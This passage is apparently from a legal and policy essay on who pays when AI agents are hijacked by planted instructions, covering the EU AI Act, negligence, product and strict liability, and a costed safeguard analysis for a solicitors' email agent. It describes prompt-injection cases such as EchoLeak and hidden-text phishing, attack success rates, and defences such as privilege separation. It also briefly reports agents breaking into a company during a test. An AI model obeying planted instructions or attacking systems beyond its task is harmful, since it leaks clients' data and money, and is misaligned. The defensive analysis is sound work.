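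### A later start and an unfinished standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the package took effect on 27 July, days before the old deadline. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
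| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A provider of a CV scorer therefore has about another year before Article 9 binds it. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which marks every passage the omnibus changed, shows no changes to that article. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU delayed the requirements without correcting what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. She is right that the delay settled nothing about residual risk, though Article 9's uncertainty is as much a problem as its severity. The legislators could have used the omnibus to state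 whether cost counts in judging residual risk, but they did not.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management. The risk management standard was still a draft. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, gives 11 November as the end of the draft's public consultation in Germany.

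The standards bodies may now finish quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the consultation result is positive. The bodies would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. If the risk management draft takes this route, its first version may appear without the minimum levels of safety that critics want.

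### Systemic risk and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots and agents. It treats the most capable as carrying "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate this risk but does not specify how much may remain.

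The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, asks providers to answer that question themselves. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs the chapter on safety and security has to work through four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks of its model. These must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
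2. Define measurable tiers for each risk, usually based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
3. Explain how it uses those tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.
4. Go ahead only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. Otherwise it must strengthen the safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

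For example, a provider might decide that a model that helps novices plan a cyberattack is acceptable only if its safeguards stop nearly all such requests. The provider chooses both the tier and the meaning of "nearly all". Article 9 has the same weakness, but the code makes the choice easier to challenge because the provider must justify its criteria in a document sent to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

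An ordinary theft through an email agent is too small to count as a systemic risk. But millions of agents may run on one model, and a single method of attack might work against many of them. Providers following the code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists, so a provider could reasonably be expected to consider such a mass attack. No deployer could assess that risk alone, since each sees only its own agent.

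Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

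Signing the code does not fully protect a provider. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance, and by October the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed every step of the code but still accepted too much risk. To do so, it would have to explain how much risk it considers acceptable, which is not yet defined in the Act or the code.

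## Compensation claims for harm from a known flaw

Fines that the Commission imposes on providers under the AI Act go into public funds, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation. If an AI agent sends a client's savings to a thief, the client must sue under another law. The thief has usually disappeared, so the client will sue the deployer or the provider. If the deployer did everything reasonably practicable, a court has to decide whether the deployer or the blameless client should bear the loss.

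### Negligence and the careful deployer

To win a negligence claim, the client must prove that the deployer owed a duty of care, caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care, and could have foreseen harm of that kind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that foreseeability is hard to show for AI agents, since one prompt may lead to hundreds of decisions the user did not expect. It adds that negligence claims may become more relevant as people learn what agents can do wrong. For prompt injection, the agencies' warnings have already made the danger foreseeable.

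The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbour when six of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the bargee had left 21 hours before the barges broke away, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour.

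Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when:

B < P × L

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. Each year there is a 2% chance that a planted instruction will make the agent send £100,000 of a client's money to a thief, so the expected loss (P × L) is £2,000 a year. If an approval step would prevent the loss, the firm is negligent to leave it out at £1,500 a year, but not at £5,000. Under the British test of gross disproportion, with a disproportion factor of 10, the firm would have to pay for the step at any cost up to £20,000 a year.

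Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer. The bookkeeping firm could not know that its risk was 2%, but sometimes it does not need an exact figure. If the approval step costs £200 a year, leaving it out is negligent unless the yearly chance of losing £100,000 is below 0.2%.

Hand's ruling on the barge *Anna C* is as useful for AI as his formula. The barge's owner was not to blame when the barges broke loose, so it could recover all its losses from the collision. But it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because a bargee would have called for help had one been aboard. A deployer may likewise be blameless when its agent follows a planted instruction, but negligent if nobody was watching when the agent began emptying an account. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and ruled only that someone should have been aboard during daylight working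 hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

### Custom, and a chatbot's bad advice

A deployer might reply that no other firm in its trade has an approval step. The owner of two tugs tried a similar argument after two coal barges they were towing sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, and four other tows took shelter. The tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios belonged to the crew and did not work. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had broken no custom of the trade. It still lost, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts have the final word on what care requires. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of the 1932 opinion, which Hand also wrote.

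The radios were cheap and fairly reliable, which made this an easier case than many AI cases will be. An approval step for payments to new accounts is similar, since ordinary software can enforce it. A court would have less reason to blame a firm for not using an experimental filter that misses many attacks. Still, under this case, once a few firms adopt a cheap, effective safeguard, their competitors will find it harder to defend leaving it out.

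A deployer cannot escape liability by blaming the AI system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled out the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Christopher Rivers (2024) decided the claim, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. He thought the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

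*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same position by arguing from legal principle that an AI agent cannot owe a legal duty, so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, has a similar effect. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

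*Moffatt* does not establish how much care is enough. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no precautions to weigh, much as the Coal Board had no assessment of its road. The case also involved no attacker. A deployer that could produce its tests, access settings and logs would have a much better defence. If it had adopted every safeguard whose burden was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, it would have done more than Hand's formula requires, and the client would probably recover nothing in negligence.

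### A safer design for the same agent

In the United States the client might instead sue the provider, arguing that the agent was a defective product. This depends first on whether an agent is a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the American distinction between products and services as unsettled and notes that agents straddle the two. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot app's design to proceed, but that was an early ruling by one trial court. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents going wrong, notes that legal scholars have proposed defective design as a route to compensation, but finds that courts have no established doctrine for such failures.

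If the agent is a product, the usual test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law by the American Law Institute that judges often follow. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Many states expect the claimant to prove that such an alternative existed. California is easier on claimants because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

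The client could compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that cannot pay a new account until a person approves. She would have to show that this version would probably have prevented her loss without unreasonable expense or inconvenience. She would not have to prove that anyone knows how to fix prompt injection.

The provider might object that the client is describing a different product. Courts have some sympathy with this argument, since a motorcycle is not defective merely because a car protects its driver better. An agent that could not read messages from strangers would arguably be a different product, because reading them is most of what an email agent is for. But an agent that stops for approval before paying a new account still reads email and pays bills, so the objection is weaker there. The provider's stronger reply would be that it had supplied the approval step and the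 deployer had switched it off, in which case the client should be suing the deployer.

Congress has considered letting people bring such claims under federal law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers that failed to take reasonable care in designing them. A year later, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their own agents.

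### Are AI agents "unavoidably unsafe"?

An older rule in American law seems to fit a flaw nobody can fix. Comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) concerns products that are "quite incapable of being made safe" in the present state of knowledge. Its main example is the Pasteur vaccine for rabies. The vaccine sometimes did serious damage, but untreated rabies led to a dreadful death, so selling the vaccine was justified. The seller of such a product is not strictly liable for the harm it does if the seller prepared it properly and gave an adequate warning.

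Courts have mostly applied comment k to drugs, vaccines and some medical devices, and they disagree about how broadly to apply it. California has protected prescription drugs as a class. In *Toner v Lederle Laboratories* (1987), a case about a whooping cough vaccine, the Supreme Court of Idaho required a manufacturer seeking protection to show that the particular product's benefits exceeded its risks and that no feasible alternative served the same purpose with less risk.

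An AI agent would have trouble meeting Idaho's second condition. In 1965 nobody could remove the danger from the rabies vaccine and still prevent rabies, but a provider can remove most of the danger from an invoice agent by limiting whom it may pay, and the agent will still process invoices. The flaw in the model is unavoidable for now, but the provider chooses whether to give the agent unrestricted access to a bank account.

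An email agent also offers most firms a much smaller benefit than the rabies vaccine offered a patient bitten by a rabid dog. The agent reduces the wage bill, whereas the vaccine prevented death. The patient or doctor could also read the vaccine's warning and decide whether to take the risk, but a warning to a deployer does not reach the clients and correspondents whom the agent may harm. Comment k might reasonably protect the provider of a narrowly limited agent with a large benefit, such as one that reads incoming messages for a hospital and can only mark the urgent ones, but it should not protect a provider that left out a workable limit.

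American vaccine law later added a compensation fund, which comment k lacks. Congress set it up in 1986 to pay people injured by childhood vaccines, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, and financed it with a tax on each dose. In *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that the same statute bars lawsuits against manufacturers over a vaccine's design. AI companies that want similar protection for an unavoidable flaw should expect legislators to ask who will pay the victims.

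### The new European rules

In the European Union, liability for defective products does not depend on fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but a large software update that changes a product's purpose or raises its risk can make it count as a new product. An AI agent on sale since 2025 could therefore come under the directive if its provider updates it to make payments. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where a 1987 Act based on the old law remains in force.

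Software is a product under the directive, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. So does a firm that puts its own name on an agent somebody else built, or that develops one for its own use. A deployer that assembles an agent from a rented model could therefore become a manufacturer, while one that only uses a finished product normally would not. If the rented model is a defective component, its provider is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially.

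A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a court need not find out what the victim believed. The directive's preamble says that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. That makes it hard for a provider to argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that resists planted instructions because everyone has heard that agents obey them. The public may reasonably accept that a model will sometimes be fooled and still expect that one email cannot unlock a nursing home's doors.

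Cybersecurity enters the test in several places:

1. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective.
2. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.
3. A manufacturer that still controls its software is liable for defects that arise after sale, including those due to missing security updates.
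4. An attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

If courts read the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known vulnerabilities as covering prompt injection in general, from December 2027 a victim whose type of injury is eligible for compensation could start with a presumption that almost any agent was defective. If they read it as covering only specific attack methods, the presumption would arise only where the manufacturer had failed to block a known method.

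The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds it. In a technically complex case, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, so someone harmed by an AI system does not have to explain how it works internally.

### Known and undiscoverable defects

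The closest defence to "nobody could have prevented this" is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer's own ignorance does not help it. Member states may refuse the defence for some kinds of product.

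Prompt injection has been publicly known since 2022, which seems to defeat this defence. The directive refers to discovering the *defectiveness* of the product, and an agent that follows instructions from strangers is defective, if at all, because of that tendency. A provider could argue that the defect was instead the particular sentence the attacker used, which no one had seen before. But a court that treated every new wording as a new defect would give providers a defence against almost every successful attack. The mine owner in *Marshall* escaped liability because nobody could find slickenside before a fall. An AI provider would know about the weakness but be unable to remove it, and the directive has no separate defence for that.

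A manufacturer that took every reasonably practicable precaution can still be liable, because those precautions are not a defence if a court finds its product defective. It may argue that the product was not defective because the remaining risk was low enough, and courts will probably consider practicable alternatives when they decide this.

### The losses that Europe leaves out

This strictness applies to only a few kinds of loss. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Only individuals can claim. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property, does not qualify, and neither do breaches of privacy or discrimination. The effect on claims over a hijacked agent would be roughly as follows, assuming that a court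 found the agent defective:

| What the agent does | Claim under the directive | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, for material loss | Contract |
| Reveals a hidden address, and a former partner injures the resident | Probably | Data protection, negligence |
| Sends a client's savings to a thief | No | Contract, negligence |
| Leaks private emails | No | Data protection |
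| Deletes a company's accounts | No | Contract |
| Approves a cheat's CV over an honest candidate's | No | Few, and uncertain |

The thefts and leaks that most concern security agencies are largely in the rows marked "No". ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between harm to people and lost money. It reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by their own AI agents. The directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to escape liability for an injury, but it does not restrict contracts that assign financial losses to customers.

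A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people left out. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm. The client would still have had to show that the firm was careless, but she could more easily have proved that this caused her loss.

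The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that one of the Parliament's committees had called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

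Legislators have since reopened the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar view of risks from autonomous agents that month. The AI Act may prevent some harm, but it is a poor answer to calls for a liability act because it does not provide compensation.

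### Should a careful firm still pay?

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. Support for applying strict liability to AI companies grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

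In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) bases his case for strict liability on residual risk. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite, because debris may land somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes reasonable care. He argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in such a fast-changing field. He would let victims claim from both the company that hosts a model and the one that uses it.

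Porcaro accepts that the dynamite rule traditionally concerns physical harm, so courts would have to stretch it to cover stolen money or data. The rule also normally excludes activities in common use, such as driving, and most American drivers are liable only if they are careless. Answering email with an AI agent is becoming just as ordinary. A legislature could make deployers strictly liable for an ordinary activity much more easily than a court could.

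The fairness argument for strict liability applies beyond dangerous activities such as using dynamite. A deployer chooses to use an agent with a known flaw, keeps the savings and can insure against claims, while the person who loses money may not know that the agent exists. Strict liability also discourages uses that do more harm than good. Suppose an agent saves a firm £400 a year but causes other people an average of £500 of harm a year, even with every reasonable safeguard in place. A firm liable only for negligence would use the agent because it would pay for none of that harm. Strict liability would remove the firm's reason to use it, since the expected compensation would exceed the savings.

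The main argument for letting a firm defend itself by proving that it did all that was reasonably practicable is that this can lead to better safeguards. Return to the bookkeeping firm, whose agent causes an average loss of £2,000 a year. Suppose the only safeguard available is a filter that costs £1,200 and halves the loss. If every victim claims, the firm's yearly costs are:

| Rule | Without the filter | With the filter |
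|---|---|---|
| Negligence, using Hand's formula | £0 | £1,200 |
| Strict liability | £2,000 | £2,200 |
| Liability unless the firm did all that was reasonably practicable | £2,000 | £1,200 |

Only the last rule gives the firm a financial reason to buy the filter. Under Hand's formula, the firm isn't negligent without the filter, because it costs £1,200 and prevents only £1,000 of loss. Under strict liability, paying the claims is cheaper than buying the filter. If strict liability comes with the defence, the firm needs the filter to escape all liability, because £1,200 is not grossly disproportionate to £1,000. But its clients then bear the remaining £1,000 of loss a year themselves. If the filter cost £2,500, the firm would save money by paying the claims instead, although the British test would still require the filter. Compensation alone therefore cannot enforce the gross disproportion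 test, and a regulator also needs penalties.

Encouraging safeguards and compensating victims are easier to achieve separately. A regulator could penalise firms that omit reasonably practicable safeguards, while deployers could be liable to compensate victims of the residual risk even if they had been careful. A firm that proved it had good safeguards would avoid a penalty and would probably pay a lower insurance premium. British payment firms already do something similar. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost even if both were careful.

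Strict liability also has drawbacks. Kahn warns that it could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies into competing with their own customers. The European exemption for non-commercial open-source software partly addresses the first problem. Insurance may also be harder to obtain than supporters expect, because one new attack could hit thousands of policyholders who use the same model. Some agents benefit the public by much more than their deployers earn from them, so full liability could end uses worth keeping. For those uses, a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries would be better than leaving victims uncompensated.

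### Following the regulator's standard

Under the European directive, meeting an official standard gives firms very little protection from claims. A manufacturer is not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, for example if the law forced it to use a faulty component. But it can still be liable when its product met every requirement. American product law generally treats compliance with a safety regulation as relevant but not conclusive evidence. In *Baker*, by contrast, the official noise limit protected the average British employer from claims for years.

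Under a 2018 Ohio statute, a company that reasonably follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence to claims that poor security caused a data breach. When the framework changes, the company has a year to comply with the new version. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would give AI developers some immunity when professionals use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about their models, so the bill would reward disclosure more than safeguards.

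A protected standard gives small deployers a clear target, and they are more likely to adopt an approval step if it protects them legally. But Hand's objection to custom applies to standards as well, since an entire industry may persuade a regulator to set the standard too low. Ohio's one-year grace period would be far too long for prompt injection, because a new attack can make a filter useless within weeks.

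Compliance should therefore create a presumption that the firm took reasonable care, and the presumption should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. A claimant could overturn it by showing that the firm knew more than the regulator, as Courtaulds did about noise. For example, a deployer whose own logs recorded three successful attacks in March could not rely in April on a standard written in January. The presumption would protect the deployer from a finding of negligence or a penalty, but the deployer would still have to repay the client under a no-fault scheme.

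## An email agent put through the test

A hypothetical firm of solicitors that handles house sales uses an AI agent to read email from buyers, estate agents, banks and strangers, open client files to find answers, and send replies. An outsider could email an instruction that makes the agent send a client's file to a thief, or send a buyer false bank details for her deposit. The firm cannot remove this flaw from the model, so it would have to apply the British test to each safeguard it could add. The Health and Safety at Work Act does not cover stolen deposits or leaked files, so the calculation below assumes that Parliament has extended the test to them.

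### Attacks on email agents so far

The best-documented case is still EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, explain that the email got past Microsoft's existing filter for planted instructions. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. It adds that Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to act, and that there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

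Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the security firm Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and that the fix was in place by June. For several months, firms using Copilot were exposed to an attack they had not heard of and could not have patched, though they could have limited which files Copilot was able to open. The solicitors' agent combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out, and Willison warns against any system that has all three.

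Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and email agents. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed the same month. Financial controllers received fake invoices for about $88,000, containing text hidden from people but readable by an agent. Trent does not report that any agent obeyed it. The solicitors therefore know that such emails are circulating, but neither report gives a success rate they could use in a calculation.

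### Published success rates

Anthropic publishes the most detailed attack success rates. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes the Gray Swan test. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. When Fable 5.1 used software tools, as an email agent does, instead of clicking on a screen, the rate was 0.0%.

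These rates depend heavily on the test, yet a firm that put 0.0% into its calculation would conclude that it needed no safeguards. Opus 5's original rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts became 4.8% in the September document, which used a version of the test with 670 more attacks. A firm that had relied on the first figure would have had to more than double it, even though nothing at the firm had changed.

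A stronger attacker makes a much bigger difference. Gray Swan also runs Shade, an automated attacker that improves by learning which attacks work. In tests on coding agents, it had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded was:

| Model | Earlier version of Shade | Stronger version | Stronger version, with Anthropic's filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
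| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios later used to test it. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and repeated attempts may alert the target. Coding also differs from answering email. But a criminal can often subscribe to the same email product as the solicitors and practise on his own copy, where nobody will notice his failed attempts.

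Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the stronger test came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter blocks Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A firm that pays for Fable 5.1 may therefore have some of its email read by Opus 4.8.

Firms that use other developers' models may have less information about the risk. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 did not give attack success rates for each type of use, or show how those rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker.

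The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1 and reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November.

### Designs that limit what the agent can do

The firm can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and limit the consequences. David C recommends this approach, and he prefers limits that ordinary software enforces to filters that try to keep malicious text away from the model. He refers readers to two papers from 2025, one on a system called CaMeL and one on a set of simpler designs.

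The second paper is by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They apply it to an email and calendar assistant in three ways:

1. **Approval.** The user checks each message before the assistant sends it. This stops many attacks if the user is alert, but tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and even a careful reader may miss data concealed in a reply. Skipping the check for internal messages is also risky, because an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve something.
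2. **A fixed plan.** The assistant decides on its actions before it reads any email or calendar entry. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it commits to reading the calendar and sending one message to the boss's address. An instruction planted in the calendar cannot add another recipient, but it can change what the message contains.
3. **Two models.** One model reads outside text and has no tools. The other has the tools but never sees the text. It can tell ordinary software to send whatever the first model wrote, without reading it. An attacker can still corrupt the draft.

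CaMeL combines the second and third ideas. A model turns the user's request into a short computer program before any untrusted text arrives, and fixed rules control where data may go while the program runs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this kind of assistant to lose little usefulness under a fixed plan, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on what strangers write. That is true of an assistant that takes orders from its user, but less so of the solicitors' agent, whose job is to answer whatever arrives. The agent can follow a fixed plan for "Send Mrs Shah her completion date", but not for "deal with this morning's email" unless the firm first sorts email into a few types and fixes a plan for each.

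Tests of such designs give very different results. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) used seL4, a small and very secure operating system core, to give an agent only the functions each task required. Attacks succeeded 6–7% of the time, compared with 46–49% when the agent had every function. The test used an old AI model, and the researchers took the list of functions for each task from the test's answer key, whereas the solicitors would have to guess which functions a task required.

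*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) split the work between one agent that reads and another that has the dangerous tools. This alone reduced successful attacks by a factor of 323, and requiring a strict format for messages between the two agents reduced them to zero. But 63.7% of the planted instructions still appeared in the summaries sent to the second agent, so the result depended on that agent not acting on them. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a similar design in which the reading agent may send only short hints. A firm can trade usefulness for security by limiting how much the hints contain. In tests, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness, but it has no guarantee.

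*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less encouraging results. One control on privileges reduced the share of tasks completed by 64–75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured its effect. A CaMeL-style control reduced task completion less but hardly changed the attack success rate. The researchers built their own versions of the controls for agents that run commands on a computer, and implemented only part of CaMeL, so the results do not prove that the original fails. They do mean that the solicitors should measure the lost work on their own email before relying on anyone's estimate.

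### Does official advice amount to good practice?

A firm that follows relevant good practice can usually skip the cost comparison. But HSE warns that a guidance document may cover only some of the risks, and the firm then has to assess the rest itself.

The most complete candidate comes from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI (2025) announced its specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 provisions that a firm can track. In December it published a successor as a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Several provisions bear directly on an email agent:

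- The firm must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess their risks.
- A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the firms that run its system, and they must tell their users.
- A firm that relies on human oversight as a safeguard must maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.
- The firm must test the system before using it, log what it does, and have a plan for incidents and recovery.

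The standard is weaker on how much protection is enough. Under it, firms choose controls by weighing cost and other considerations "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", which leaves out the buyer whose deposit is at stake. The phrase "needs to function" is also loose, because a firm can describe its agent's function so broadly that the agent needs every file. The introduction mentions prompt injection, but the provision on analysing threats lists three other attacks as examples.

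David C's advice is closer to what the British test requires, because it ranks safeguards in order of preference and suggests removing privileges while an agent reads outside email. But he wrote it for every kind of system, not specifically email agents.

On some points, the two documents together come close to relevant good practice. A firm would have little defence if its agent kept no logs or held permissions it never used. But neither document settles whether an agent that reads strangers' email may open client files, and HSE has no list of accepted AI safeguards. The solicitors therefore have to compare costs and benefits themselves.

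### The calculation

Every figure in this calculation, and in the variations on it below, is assumed. Two planted instructions succeed each year, and each costs £250,000, counting everyone's losses and not only the firm's. The expected loss is therefore £500,000 a year. The firm considers three safeguards, one after another:

| Safeguard (all figures assumed) | Yearly cost | Loss before it | Share prevented | Loss prevented | Cost ÷ loss prevented |
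|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming email | £40,000 | £500,000 | 50% | £250,000 | 0.16 |
| Removing privileges while the agent reads outside email | £300,000 | £250,000 | 90% | £225,000 | 1.33 |
| Human approval of every action | £400,000 | £25,000 | 60% | £15,000 | 26.7 |

The filter saves far more than it costs. Removing privileges costs £75,000 a year more than it saves, so a firm could refuse it under Learned Hand's plain balance of cost against benefit, but not under a test of gross disproportion, even with a disproportion factor of 2. Requiring approval for every action costs almost 27 times what it saves, so the firm could refuse it even with a factor of 10. With the first two measures in place, the residual risk would be £25,000 a year, or about one successful attack every ten years.

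Most of the £300,000 would be lost output, because staff would have to finish the work that the restricted agent could no longer do. If the agent saves £800,000 of staff time a year and loses 70% of its usefulness, about as much as in the *INFUSE* tests, removing privileges costs £560,000 and the ratio rises to 2.5. The firm would still have to remove them if the factor were 10, but not if it were 2, so a regulator that didn't set the factor would leave it unclear whether the firm had to act.

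After ruling out human approval of every action, the firm should still consider requiring it for some. Stopping there would repeat the Coal Board's argument about propping every road. Suppose the firm requires approval only for messages that contain bank details or send a file to a new address. If this costs £30,000 a year and prevents half of the remaining £25,000 in harm, the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.4. That is below the factor of 10, so the firm must do it. The person approving the messages should also be less tired, because there are fewer requests.

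### Why the order matters

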